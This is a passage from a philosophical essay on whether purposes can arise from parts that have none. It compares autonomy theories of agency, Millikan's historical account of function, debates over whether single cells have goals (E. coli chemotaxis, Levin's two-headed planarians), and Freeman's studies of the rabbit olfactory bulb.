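A baby who kicks harder once the ribbon comes off the mobile behaves as though something has gone wrong, but self-organisation does not by itself explain why anything should count as wrong. Barandiaran and Rama point out that if goals were simply attractors, a system could never fail, because whatever state it ended up in would be an attractor and therefore its goal. The main goal of every living thing would be to die, since they all die eventually. The finger experiments have the same gap. When someone tries to hold the anti-phase pattern and slips, the model represents the slip as a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, which does not explain why the person has failed.

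A purpose therefore needs a standard that the activity can fall short of. If the purpose is original, the standard can't come from an experimenter or an onlooker. Autonomy theorists, a loose group of biologists and philosophers, think it comes from the fact that living things exist only as long as they keep doing something. Unlike a pebble, which can last for centuries without doing anything, a cell soon falls apart if its chemistry stops for good.

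### A cell that makes itself

In the early 1970s Maturana and Varela named this kind of organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make components. The components keep regenerating the network and mark it off from its surroundings as a unit in space.

A bacterium's membrane is a thin film, made largely of fatty molecules, that holds in the raw materials and the enzymes, the proteins that speed up the cell's reactions. Some of those reactions make new fatty molecules, which replace the ones the membrane loses. The membrane would wear out without these reactions, and they would stop without the membrane because the cell's contents would drift apart. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars and relies on other firms for its walls and machines.

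This definition leaves little room for a living cell to do badly, because a network either regenerates itself or it doesn't. A starving cell satisfies the definition as fully as a well-fed one until it dies. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that an organism also needs adaptivity, the ability to register that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and to change course before it reaches them. A cell can do this better or worse while it is still alive.

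Other theorists wanted to define the circle of self-production more exactly, because circles are common in nature. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and the sea feeds the clouds that bring more rain, but this cycle has no obvious purpose. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, look for the circle among constraints. A constraint affects a process but stays the same during it. For example, an enzyme speeds up a reaction and a membrane keeps molecules in, and both remain intact.

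Over longer periods, constraints wear out and something has to replace them. Suppose an enzyme helps to make the membrane's fatty molecules. Each reaction takes a fraction of a second, while the enzyme lasts for hours. The membrane, in turn, holds in the ingredients the cell uses to make new copies of the enzyme. The enzyme and the membrane each constrain a process that maintains the other. Montévil and Mossio use the term "closure" for a set of constraints in which each depends on others in the set and helps to maintain others. The water cycle lacks closure, since the sunlight that drives it and most of the ground that channels it would be there anyway. A system that is closed in this sense still exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, as the bacterium does when it takes in food and gives off heat.

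On this theory, closure gives each part a function. The membrane is supposed to hold the cell's contents in because the rest of the cell depends on this, and the membrane depends on the rest of the cell. Alvaro Moreno and Mossio generalise the point. They treat maintaining the whole organisation as the goal of an organism's activities, and judge those activities by what the organisation needs to exist. The standard can be quite specific. Barandiaran and Rama note that a heart has to pump at a certain rate, and that someone who has not breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster than someone who has.

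What more does such a system need in order to act? Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, as the bacterium does by building its membrane.
- **Asymmetry.** The system is the source of its activity. A bacterium that drifts towards food on a current is not acting, but one that spends energy turning its whip-like flagella is.
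- **Normativity.** The system regulates its activity according to a standard. A bacterium changes direction less often while the sugar around it is increasing, so it tends to end up where it can feed.

They define an agent as an autonomous system that helps to sustain itself by adjusting its interactions with its environment. They think even simple precursors of cells can qualify. Their definition does not require an agent to be alive, although Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider it highly unlikely that anything outside biology achieves closure.

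### A candle flame and a storm

A candle flame keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax, the liquid wax climbs the wick and burns, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. A hurricane does something similar over a warm sea. Moist air rises, its vapour condenses and gives off heat, and the heat makes the air rise faster, which pulls in more moist air. If a system has a purpose whenever its activity helps it to persist, the flame and the hurricane have purposes.

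The 2009 definition gives a reason to exclude flames and hurricanes. A flame does not change its activity when the wax runs low, and a hurricane does not turn back from the coast, where it will lose its supply of warm water. The flame also does not make its own wick. Mossio and Bich nevertheless describe it as controversial whether such simpler self-organising systems determine their own existence in the relevant sense. The uncertainty matters because a flame does help to keep itself burning. If it has no purpose, self-maintenance is not enough for purpose, and regulation must be part of the standard.

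Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, use a different test for whether a system has goals. They start from the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes self-organising systems as reducing the mismatch between what a model predicts and what reaches them. A physicist can describe the weather this way too, so Beni and Friston add that a system has goals in the full sense only if its model covers the future results of actions it might take. People can meet this requirement, but the weather, including the hurricane, cannot. The requirement may also exclude the bacterium, which steers by comparing the sugar around it now with the sugar a few seconds ago.

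### Habits as something to maintain

A theory that ties purposes to survival alone gives the wrong result for a hunger strike. A prisoner who refuses food until the government meets a demand has a clear purpose, and secretly eating a biscuit would be a failure to carry it out. Under the theory, though, eating the biscuit is a success and the strike is a malfunction, because the only standard is whether the body stays alive.

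Barandiaran and Rama extend the autonomy account from metabolism to behaviour. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which flowing water deepens so that it channels more water. Each use of a habit similarly strengthens the nerve connections and muscles that produce it. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject with an identity. But a person's habits and skills also support one another, as when reaching for the fridge door depends on standing steadily. Together they form a web that can persist or break down, and maintaining this web sets standards beyond those of staying alive.

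Within the web, a goal is a temporary attractor. Barandiaran and Rama picture a ball that reshapes an elastic blanket as it rolls across it. A thirsty person's movements converge on getting a drink, despite obstacles. Once the person has drunk, the attractors change and their movements converge on something else.

Missing an attractor of this kind can count as failure because the attractor is connected to other goals. Barandiaran and Rama imagine a party guest who wants ginger ale in a favourite tall glass. The guest needs both the drink and the glass, but the drink could come from the fridge, the pantry, a shop or a café. An empty fridge is a setback, so the guest tries the pantry. If every source fails, the plan fails, and the guest must find another way to feel at ease among friends. Each step succeeds or fails according to the goal it serves, and the final goal is to maintain the whole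 web of goals.

This leads them to requirements that an observer can partly check. A goal has to shape how the behaviour starts, continues and ends. Along the way, the system must be able to correct for disturbances or switch to another method. After a failure, it must adjust its attempt, try something else, or give up and turn to a goal that makes sense given the failure. A broken washing machine that keeps repeating the same programme does not qualify. Neither does a machine that stops and records an error, if the error has no further effect on it.

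Barandiaran and Rama apply these requirements to a mistake that Piaget described in infants of about eight to twelve months. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant searches in A again. Barandiaran and Rama argue that a habit of going to A, built up over the earlier trials, competes with the goal of getting the toy. Searching in A follows the habit, but it is a mistake by the standard of the goal.

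Infants look at other people more after a mistaken search, which suggests that they notice something is wrong. But the most important evidence that the standard is the infant's own would be what infants do next if nobody restarts the trial, and Barandiaran and Rama found little published information about this. Their report that some go straight on to B relies on what experimental psychologists told them privately.

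They also distinguish having a purpose from intending something. An intentional agent can reorder its own goals by committing to one and ranking others below it. They suggest that infants who keep searching in A have a purpose but lack full intentional control over the search. The hunger striker has that control to an unusual degree, since the demand outranks even hunger. On this extended account, the strike maintains the commitments that make up the striker's identity, and eating the biscuit would damage them.

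This works only up to a point, because habits and commitments need a living body. A hunger striker who is prepared to die has a goal whose pursuit may destroy the web of them along with the metabolism. An autonomy theorist could reply that the strike keeps the striker's life coherent while shortening it, but that kind of coherence does not keep the striker in existence. It seems more plausible that self-maintenance explains how creatures come to have goals at all, and that some goals can then undermine it. In that case, however, eating the biscuit is a failure because of the striker's commitment, and self-maintenance no longer supplies the standard for that purpose.

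### Purposes from the past

In Millikan's theory of function, the standard comes from history instead. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, so the function of a heart is to pump. A deformed heart that has never pumped properly is still supposed to do so, because of the hearts it descends from.

Millikan's theory accounts well for behaviour that shortens life. Pacific salmon swim up rivers, spawn and die. The journey does not maintain the salmon, but similar journeys helped their ancestors to leave offspring. Autonomy theorists need a further argument for this case, for instance that reproduction maintains an organisation across generations. Natural selection did not favour starving for a political demand, as a hunger striker does, but Millikan can say that it favoured brain mechanisms that form new goals, and that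 a new goal gets its standard from what those mechanisms are for.

The two theories disagree about a thought experiment that the philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, killing Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turning the tree into his exact physical double. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house and appears to greet his friends. Davidson argued that it could not recognise them, because it had never met them, and that its words would mean nothing. He was concerned with how a person's past dealings with the world give content to thoughts, not with natural selection. But Swampman has no evolutionary history either, so on Millikan's theory its heart has no function, and when it reaches for a glass of water it isn't trying to drink. On the autonomy theory, its heart has a function immediately, because the rest of the body already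 depends on it.

The second verdict is easier to accept. If Swampman's heart began to flutter, a doctor would think something was wrong with it without needing to know whether Swampman had ancestors. Millikan had already accepted the opposite verdict in 1984, for an accidental double in her own thought experiment. She argues that her theory describes what functions are in real organisms, all of which have ancestors, and that intuitions about a fantastic coincidence don't count against it.

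That is a reasonable defence of a theory in biology. The choice still affects step 3 of the seven-step argument, because present organisation is enough for purposes on the autonomy theory but not on Millikan's.

### A fact or a standard

According to Fulda's summary in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, autonomy theorists reason that certain effects have to occur if a system is to exist, so the system ought to produce them. Critics object that the premise states a fact about causes, and that no "ought" follows from it. A match must be dry to light, but a wet match has not done anything wrong. Similarly, a cell must keep its membrane intact to exist, but it isn't obvious why a leaking cell has failed at something instead of merely coming to an end.

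Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, says that in agents norms take the place of laws and goals take the place of equilibria, but this only asserts the conclusion the critics doubt. A better reply begins with how much of an "ought" a purpose needs. It needs only an end by which activity can succeed or fail, so a bacterium can fail by leaking without being to blame. The difficulty is to say why one effect of the activity should be that end. A bacterium's activity keeps it alive, but also slightly warms the water around it. Of these effects, only staying alive allows the activity to continue, which singles it out without any help from an observer.

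The same objection applies to Millikan's theory. It is also just a fact that pumping helped earlier hearts to spread, so someone who demands more than facts will not be satisfied by the history of selection either. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer selection to self-maintenance.

This reply has a problem, because the heat of a candle flame also allows the flame to continue. To exclude the flame, an autonomy theorist has to appeal to regulation again, since the bacterium, unlike the flame, changes what it does according to how well it is doing.

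Fulda also objects that the autonomy account equates success with continuing to exist and failure with ceasing to exist. An animal can miss an insect it is trying to catch, or fail to lower its temperature slightly, and still survive. This objection is strong against the original idea of autopoiesis but weaker against Di Paolo's adaptivity, or against the nested goals of Barandiaran and Rama, where an empty fridge counts as a failure even though it isn't fatal.

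In a critical review of the theory, Moss raises a problem with adaptivity. If the standard is the maintenance of an organisation, it is unclear how an organism can meet it by changing that organisation. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly breaks down much of its own body. Autonomy theorists say that the organism preserves a more fundamental identity, and they stress that "autonomy" means giving oneself norms. Moss complains that this settles the matter "by etymological fiat" and asks what mechanism lets a self-maintaining organisation also transform itself. One possible answer is that the organism has to preserve some kind of closure rather than a particular set of constraints. But if any closed organisation will do, it is harder to explain why the standard belongs to this organism rather than to whatever replaces it.

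Fulda's deepest objection is that self-maintenance is the wrong kind of relation to explain purposeful behaviour. When a cheetah chases a gazelle, it turns left because the gazelle has turned left, and it would have turned right if the gazelle had gone right. It does what catching the gazelle requires in the circumstances. We can't work out what the cheetah would have done if the gazelle had gone the other way just from the fact that catching gazelles keeps cheetahs alive. Living things also usually have several ways of getting what they need, so a particular movement may not even be necessary for survival.

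Fulda contrasts two accounts of agency. The autonomy theorists' constitutive account defines an agent by its internal make-up, while the dynamical account defines it by a pattern of behaviour. On the dynamical account, a goal is a state that a system tends to reach and keep under many conditions, by selecting from a repertoire of responses according to what its surroundings offer. A bacterium in a sugar gradient, for example, can swim straight or tumble into a new direction. Its chemistry explains how it makes each movement, but the goal explains why it made this sequence of movements and not another, since a different arrangement of sugar would have led to a different sequence from the same repertoire.

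The constitutive account explains what physical organisation makes such behaviour possible, which the dynamical account leaves out. Fulda proposes combining the two in the way physicists treat viscosity. Honey, water and milk have different molecules, but all resist flowing to some degree. Physicists define viscosity by that resistance and use the molecules to explain it. Biologists could likewise define agency by its pattern of behaviour and use closure of constraints to explain how organisms produce that pattern.

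With this division of labour, closure no longer has to supply the standard of success by itself. But a guided missile also corrects its course when its target turns. Fulda does not count it as an agent, because its designers determined its goal. Since a missile may match a cheetah turn for turn, Fulda needs something besides behaviour to tell them apart, such as the way the cheetah maintains itself or the history of its kind.

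## Whether single cells have purposes

Step 2 of the argument is true in its stronger sense only if cells have no purposes of any kind. Much of the debate about this concerns the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, because biologists can explain almost molecule by molecule how it finds food.

### How a bacterium finds food

*E. coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by turning several flagella. When their motors all turn one way, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run of about a second. When some motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a more or less random direction. The bacterium can only change how long it swims before the next tumble, so it can't steer directly towards food.

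Suppose, for simplicity, that a cell could swim only straight up or straight down a nutrient gradient, at 20 micrometres a second. If runs up the gradient last 1.5 seconds on average and runs down it last 1 second, one of each takes the cell 30 micrometres up and 20 down, so it gains 10 micrometres even though half its runs go the wrong way.

Receptors, which are proteins in the cell's membrane, control the length of the runs. An active receptor switches on an enzyme that attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY, which then makes the motors reverse. When a nutrient such as the amino acid aspartate binds to a receptor, the receptor becomes less active, so the cell tumbles less.

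To reach food, the bacterium must also respond to changes in concentration. Otherwise it would make long runs wherever aspartate was plentiful, including runs that led away from the best spot. One enzyme steadily adds methyl groups, small clusters of carbon and hydrogen, to the receptors, which makes them more active. Another removes methyl groups from active receptors. When aspartate has made the receptors less active, methyl groups build up over several seconds until activity returns to normal. The number of methyl groups therefore depends on the concentration a few seconds ago, while binding depends on the concentration now. If the concentration is rising, methylation lags behind, activity stays low and the run continues.

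A simplified form of a model that Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler published in 1997 gives the rate of change of m, the average number of methyl groups on a receptor, as

dm/dt = r − bA

where A is the fraction of receptors that are active, r is the rate at which methyl groups arrive and b is the strength of removal. The number stops changing when A = r/b. If r is 0.1 and b is 0.2, half the receptors are active once the cell has adjusted, whether the water contains a little aspartate or a lot.

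Fulda used the goal to explain why a bacterium made one sequence of runs and tumbles and not another, but this causal account also predicts how the sequence would change with the arrangement of sugar, without reference to a goal. The account is also a problem for the view that a cell's goal is the value it restores after a disturbance. Methylation restores r/b, the usual activity of the receptors, and with it the usual rate of tumbling, but nothing in the mechanism sets a target for food.

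The chemistry leaves out the difference between doing well and doing badly. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly use as food. A bacterium that gathers around one of these gains nothing, though its receptors, enzymes and motors have all worked as usual. We can call this a mistake only if we take the swimming to be for feeding. To justify that, autonomy theorists can look beyond the receptors to the cell's need for food to keep going, and Millikan can look to the way such swimming helped the cell's ancestors to feed.

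### Fitch's nano-intentionality

In *Nano-intentionality* (2008), the biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch attributes goals of their own to eukaryotic cells, but not to bacteria. Eukaryotic cells have a nucleus and include amoebae, yeasts and the cells of the human body. These cells can rearrange their own material structure in response to damage, the location of nutrients or other events. Fitch calls this capacity nano-intentionality, a microscopic form of being about something.

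The rearranging matters because nothing specifies it in detail beforehand. The philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2008) gives the example of a cut in the skin, which the body closes with an improvised patch of tissue. Fitch says that no existing computer or computer component can rearrange itself in this way. A calculation doesn't change a chip's wiring, however much it changes the stored data.

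Neurons are eukaryotic cells that grow and withdraw branches as a result of what happens to them. On Fitch's account, this makes them a necessary building block for thought. Together they form a system that processes information and keeps the basic directedness of its cells. According to the summary in Conscious Entities, full intentionality arises when the system can model several options and accept or reject them.

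The blog points out that the way neurons process information accounts for most of the difference between an amoeba and a creature that can think about the weather, yet Fitch considers this kind of functional organisation insufficient in a computer. He could reply, without contradicting himself, that thought needs both the organisation and the right cells, as an arch needs both the right shape and hard stones. But we know why an arch of wet sand collapses, whereas Fitch has not yet identified what would go wrong with a thought if the parts of the brain sent the same signals but could not rebuild themselves.

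It is also hard to see why his boundary falls where it does. When *E. coli* adds methyl groups to its receptors, it too changes its own material in response to what it has met. This differs only in degree from an amoeba changing shape, though an amoeba can take on countless shapes and a receptor only a few forms.

Conscious Entities doubts that even the amoeba has any directedness of its own. The blog suggests that an amoeba is fit to survive just as a dark cloud is fit to produce rain, and that observers read any directedness into it. This comparison overlooks the amoeba's ability to push out in another direction when it meets an obstacle, whereas a cloud broken up by the wind does nothing to make rain some other way. But a thermostat also corrects itself, so if correction is enough for directedness, many more things may have it than Fitch wants.

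### Levin's scale of goals

The biologist Michael Levin of Tufts University and Resnik say that a system has a goal whenever the methods people use to study goals, such as control theory or behavioural science, work well for predicting and controlling it. The system must at least keep working towards a state despite difficulties and be able to reach it from different starting points. Levin and Resnik think a thermostat meets this standard and a chunk of granite doesn't.

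On this view, agents differ mainly in the size of their goals. Levin uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the region of space and time in which events can prompt a system to take corrective action. For a swimming *E. coli*, that region might cover a few seconds and a fraction of a millimetre. The cells in the stump of a salamander's leg work together over centimetres and weeks to regrow the missing part, although no single cell has a goal as large as a leg. A person can work for something that will happen on another continent after they die.

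Levin thinks small goals combine into larger ones when cells share information. Channels called gap junctions join many neighbouring cells and let electric current and small molecules pass between them, so what happens to one cell affects the others and the group can respond as a unit. Levin (2019) proposes in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* that goals evolved in stages, from cells that only kept their internal state steady, to memory and anticipation, to goals that belong to a whole system.

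### The two-headed flatworm

Some of Levin's best-known evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a thin slice. If someone cuts off a planarian's head and tail, the middle piece normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. The cells at both wounds have the same genes, so something else must make the wounds develop differently.

Part of the difference may be electrical. Every cell has a voltage across its membrane, which in most tissues changes slowly, without the rapid spikes of a neuron. *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories*, a review of planarian research, describes evidence that the pattern of these voltages across a tissue helps determine which structures form where.

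Néstor Oviedo, Levin and colleagues tested the role of gap junctions in the planarian *Dugesia japonica*. They cut the worms and briefly treated the pieces with a drug that closes gap junctions, which produced worms with a head at both ends. *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that when the researchers cut these two-headed worms in plain water, the pieces again grew two heads. The worms kept regrowing two heads in later rounds of cutting, long after the drug had left their tissues, even though their DNA sequence had not changed.

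Other drugs appear to have this effect too. Ivermectin, which opens chloride channels, also produces two-headed worms when the water contains enough chloride to lower the voltage across the cells' membranes. A drug that raises the voltage produces headless worms. But drugs that interfere with serotonin, dopamine and acetylcholine signalling can also produce both results, so voltage may be only one of several influences. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that decapitated worms of another species, *Girardia dorotocephala*, could regrow heads shaped like those of three other species when treated with the gap-junction blocker octanol, and that the outcome varied at random.

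Levin and Resnik describe planarian tissue as storing a memory of what it should build after an injury. One could say more simply that the tissue has at least two stable states and the drug moves it from one to the other. That is enough to explain why two heads grow back without the drug. Fingers that have switched to the in-phase pattern also stay in it, but nobody would conclude that the pattern had become their goal.

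The word "goal" adds more if cells can reach the same result by a new route when the usual one fails. Levin and Resnik give examples. Barium disrupts the movement of potassium that planarian cells depend on and makes the worm's head degenerate. Although the worm has not encountered barium before, it then changes the activity of a handful of genes and grows a new head that tolerates the chemical. Newts with extra sets of chromosomes have larger cells but grow bodies of normal size and shape, and their cells can form a kidney tubule either by communicating with one another or by bending. One could still picture this as a landscape with many paths into one valley, but the landscape would have to include paths that cells take only after an unusual injury, and the most interesting question would then be how cells find those paths.

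Levin and Resnik also defend the word as useful. In one experiment they cite, a treatment during the first 24 hours after an injury led a leg to regrow over the next year and a half. A researcher who expects cells to manage the details will look for such a brief trigger, whereas one who sees cells as simple machinery may try to control thousands of genes separately. This is a good reason for biologists to use the concept, but a weaker reason to think that the goal belongs to the tissue, especially since Levin and Resnik say that detecting agency depends on the observer.

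The experiment also leaves open whether growing a second head is a mistake, because people who agree on every measurement could still disagree about what counts as a goal. By Levin and Resnik's definition, the drug has changed the tissue's goal, and the worm achieves the new one. Millikan's theory implies that the worm has failed, because its ancestors survived with one head at the front and a tail at the back. An autonomy theorist would ask whether the two-headed body can maintain itself. It evidently can for a while, since the worms live long enough for researchers to cut them again.

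### Whether agency is an empty concept

James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, and his colleague Richard Gawne think biologists should do without the language of purpose. *Biological agency* (2025) examines the claim that all organisms, with or without a nervous system, are capable of goal-directed, self-determining activity. DiFrisco and Gawne found no empirical evidence that this idea could advance experimental research. In their view, complex feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same behaviour better.

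One of DiFrisco and Gawne's arguments is that explaining a cell's behaviour by its goals is circular. Suppose a biologist says that a bacterium swims up a gradient because its goal is to find sugar. If the only evidence for the goal is that the bacterium swims up the gradient, the goal explains nothing. To avoid the circle, the biologist has to connect the goal with some detectable feature of the bacterium other than the results of its behaviour. DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that anyone can do this without appealing to natural selection. But if selection makes something a goal, then having a goal is just a kind of adaptation, which biologists already have a word for.

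They add that people see intentions far too readily. In a 1944 film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, geometric shapes move around a screen, and viewers describe them as chasing and fighting one another. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, Ball thinks the film supports the opposite conclusion. Heider and Simmel designed the movements to suggest a story, so viewers who detect a purpose are right that there is one, and wrong only if they attribute it to the shapes.

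Ball's main reply is that agency is a phenomenon to be explained and doesn't compete with explanations by mechanism or selection. Physicists can describe melting ice in terms of hydrogen bonds between water molecules, but they still need the concept of melting. Similarly, natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not why one fox gave up a particular chase after ten seconds, which might depend on how hungry it was or whether it had cubs nearby. Ball thinks a theory of agency should explain how an organism combines such facts, sets its immediate goals and resolves conflicts between them.

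Ball accepts that the circularity objection is a good one. He answers that circuits in the fox's brain govern the chase, and that scientists can detect these circuits whether or not the fox catches anything. This is convincing for foxes. Ball extends it to phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and says that a phage pursues a bacterium through feedback between sensing and movement. But phages cannot propel themselves. They drift until they bump into a suitable cell, so they do not pursue anything. A white blood cell crawling after a bacterium would have been a better example.

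*E. coli* is a fairer test, since biologists can detect its receptors and methyl groups independently of where it ends up. But to work out what the swimming is for, they would also need to know what the bacterium lives on or how its ancestors survived. DiFrisco and Gawne are therefore right that examining the mechanism does not by itself identify a goal. They do not show that only natural selection can identify it, because the bacterium's current needs could too.

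By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Both DiFrisco and Ball think ordinary mechanisms underlie everything organisms do. In *Is Life Just Different?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026), Ball acknowledges that no proper theory of agency yet exists. The philosopher Samir Okasha told him that agency often seems "no more than a fancy synonym" for an organism's ability to respond differently in different conditions. Part of the disagreement is about which concept of agency people mean. *Concepts of Agency* (Moss, 2024) describes a range set out by Okasha, from any activity with an internal source to activity that expresses a prior intention. The swimming of *E. coli* has an internal source, but hardly anyone thinks it expresses a prior intention.

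DiFrisco still holds that whether an organism devises its own goals can be tested only if the organism can report on its mental states. This seems too strict, because it would rule out testing a three-month-old under a mobile, even though an infant who kicks harder when the mobile stops gives some evidence of trying to move it.

### Which parts of the body are candidates

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a more modest approach and ask which things could have goals at all. In their thought experiment, they imagine moving something to a random place within its normal environment. If it can maintain itself and multiply there for a time, it is a candidate for having goals. If it survives only when put back in a particular position, any goal belongs to the larger thing it is part of.

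A human gene fails the test, because a cell will not generally copy a gene that has been moved to a random place in the nucleus. An organ usually fails, because a surgeon has to reconnect it to blood vessels and nerves. Free-living cells pass, as do many cells from animal bodies, which researchers can grow in a dish. Some animal cells are too specialised to survive alone, and Bourrat and Barron give the example of the long motor neuron of large vertebrates. This example matters for step 2, because motor neurons are among the cells that move an arm towards a glass of water.

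The test is deliberately rough, and Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice of environment is partly arbitrary. It also seems to measure independence as much as goals. A newborn baby left at random in a town would die unless somebody picked it up, yet a baby is surely a better candidate for having goals than a skin cell in a dish. So the fact that a motor neuron cannot live alone is only weak evidence that it has no goals.

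### From cells to molecules

If a person's cells have purposes, step 4 has to rest on the cell and its molecules instead, and the same problem may recur there. Enzymes that copy DNA remove units that don't match, which biologists call error correction. Ball says errors can exist only where there are goals. If the goals belonged to the enzymes, molecules would have purposes too.

Bourrat and Barron's test gives a reason not to attribute purposes to anything smaller than a cell. An enzyme neither maintains itself nor multiplies, so the correction is better understood as serving the cell. The autonomous retrotransposon, a stretch of DNA that encodes the proteins needed to copy it into other parts of the genome, is an exception because it passes the test. But the water, fats and enzymes that make up most of a cell do not, so at least in the cell, purposes would still arise largely from parts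 that have none.

If cells have no purposes, step 2 is true in the strong sense and, given steps 1 and 3, people are an example of purposes arising from parts that have none. Fitch and Levin would reject this option. DiFrisco and Gawne might accept it, since they would reserve agency for creatures with complex minds.

Graded views of intentionality soften the choice between saying that single cells have purposes and saying that they don't. In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims places weak intentionality at one end of a scale and states such as beliefs at the other. An organism has weak intentionality when its internal processes are directed at things that affect its survival, and this always leads to action. Beliefs need not lead to any action. For example, someone can believe for years that black widow spiders are poisonous without meeting one.

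Sims's main example of the weak end is yeast. Some wild strains prefer glucose to galactose, another sugar. When glucose begins to run low, they start making what they need to digest galactose, although this uses energy and some glucose is left. Sims interprets this as an expectation about the future that guides action. The expectation can be wrong, as when glucose dips briefly but is generally plentiful. He also credits *E. coli* with predicting that glucose will increase in the direction it is swimming, but the methylation mechanism only has to compare the present with the recent past.

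The yeast evidence is better, because the cell prepares for a shortage that has not yet arrived. But the individual cell may not be predicting anything. If falling glucose usually led to a shortage in the past, selection would favour strains that reacted early, and each cell would need only to react to the fall. Sims is answering the philosopher Fred Adams, who regards such behaviour as a hardwired response. Adams points out that warmth in a room is the motion of its molecules, so anyone who senses the room getting warmer also senses that motion increasing. But a person can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking about molecules, so Adams concludes that thoughts have a kind of content that mere sensing lacks. Such content is hard to find in yeast, which responds to falling glucose in the same way whether we describe the fall as less sugar or as an approaching famine.

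Even if Sims is right, the scale has a lower end, since he allows that some living things may only react to their surroundings and so lack even weak intentionality. Anyone who holds a graded view still has to explain how something with a little intentionality came from things with none, though they need not identify the exact point where this happened. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, likewise denies that a sharp line separates truly cognitive systems from ones that only seem so. If purposes also come in degrees, the example of people shows only that large purposes can come from small ones, which is less than step 4 claims.

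Cells might also have purposes that contribute nothing to the person's. When thousands of people in a stadium hold up coloured cards to make a picture, they all have plans of their own, but the picture depends only on the cards. Motors could hold up the cards equally well. A committee's aims, by contrast, depend on what its members want. If neurons are like the people in the stadium, the human case still supports step 4, because the neurons' purposes make no difference to the person's. Fitch needs neurons to be more like committee members. To show this, he would have to find something that a neuron's own goals contribute to a person's purposes beyond the signals it sends.

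## How intentions form in the brain

The people in the stadium can make a picture because an organiser has told each of them which card to hold up. A brain has no such organiser, so if an intention is a pattern of activity across many neurons, the neurons have to produce it by acting on one another. Walter Freeman, a neurobiologist at the University of California, Berkeley, spent more than thirty years studying such patterns, many of them in the part of a rabbit's brain that deals with smell.

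### A smell across the whole bulb

When a rabbit sniffs, receptor neurons in its nose send signals to the olfactory bulb, which sends signals to the olfactory cortex. Because air swirls in the nose, the same scent excites a different small set of receptors at each sniff. The rabbit recognises the scent anyway, so something in its brain must respond in the same way to different inputs.

In *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world*, Skarda and Freeman (1987) describe an experiment with five thirsty rabbits. The researchers trained the rabbits to lick in response to one odour, which was followed by water after two seconds, and only to sniff at another, which was never followed by water. A grid of 64 electrodes, half a millimetre apart, covered about a fifth of the surface of each rabbit's left olfactory bulb. Each electrode picked up the combined electrical activity of thousands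 of cells.

As a rabbit inhaled, the irregular background activity gave way to a burst of regular waves that lasted a fraction of a second. Within each burst, the wave had the same shape at every electrode but was stronger at some than at others. When the odour stayed the same, the wave's shape still changed from sniff to sniff, but the pattern of where it was stronger and weaker did not.

The researchers could tell from these maps which odour a rabbit had smelled, at well above chance, in four of the five animals. The fifth rabbit had failed to learn to tell the odours apart, and its maps did not differ reliably between them. No subset of electrodes carried the information by itself. Skarda and Freeman concluded that every neuron in the bulb takes part in recognising every smell. This goes beyond what they recorded, since an electrode that averages thousands of cells cannot show that each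 one contributed. But the recordings count against the idea that a small patch of the bulb identifies the smell and the rest of the bulb follows.

The map also depends on what the animal has learned. In *The Physiology of Perception*, Freeman (1991) shows the map of a rabbit that had learned to associate sawdust with a reward. After the rabbit also learned to recognise banana, sawdust produced a different map. Freeman took this to mean that experience dominates the bulb's activity more than the stimulus does. But in the earlier paper, when a change in training altered what an odour meant, the maps changed by only about 7 per cent of their ordinary variation between sessions. Experience clearly contributes to the map, but "dominates" seems too strong.

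Freeman attributed the maps to training. When an animal gets a reward, connections strengthen between the neurons that the odour has excited together in the bulb. He proposed that these neurons form an assembly, so that a signal to any few of them soon excites the rest. Hunger, thirst or a threat makes the whole system more sensitive, and neurons already excited respond more strongly to further input. A few receptors can therefore set off a burst across the entire bulb.

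He thought the bulb's activity between bursts is chaotic in the mathematical sense. It looks random but has an underlying order, and a very small input can tip it into a different pattern. On his account, each familiar smell has its own attractor, and learning a new smell adds an attractor and slightly alters the others. Part of his evidence was that the bulb and the olfactory cortex both become abnormally quiet when surgeons disconnect them, so neither produces the chaos alone. Much of the rest came from a computer model of the olfactory system that reproduced the recordings, though other models might have reproduced them too.

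### Causes that run in a circle

The neurons produce the burst, which in turn changes how readily each neuron fires. Freeman called this kind of feedback circular causality. An audience's applause sometimes falls into a common rhythm in a similar way. Each person adjusts to the clapping they hear and adds to it, so a rhythm forms that nobody chose. Circular causality explains how a pattern can form with nobody in charge, but it does not show that the pattern has any power beyond that of the parts and their interactions.

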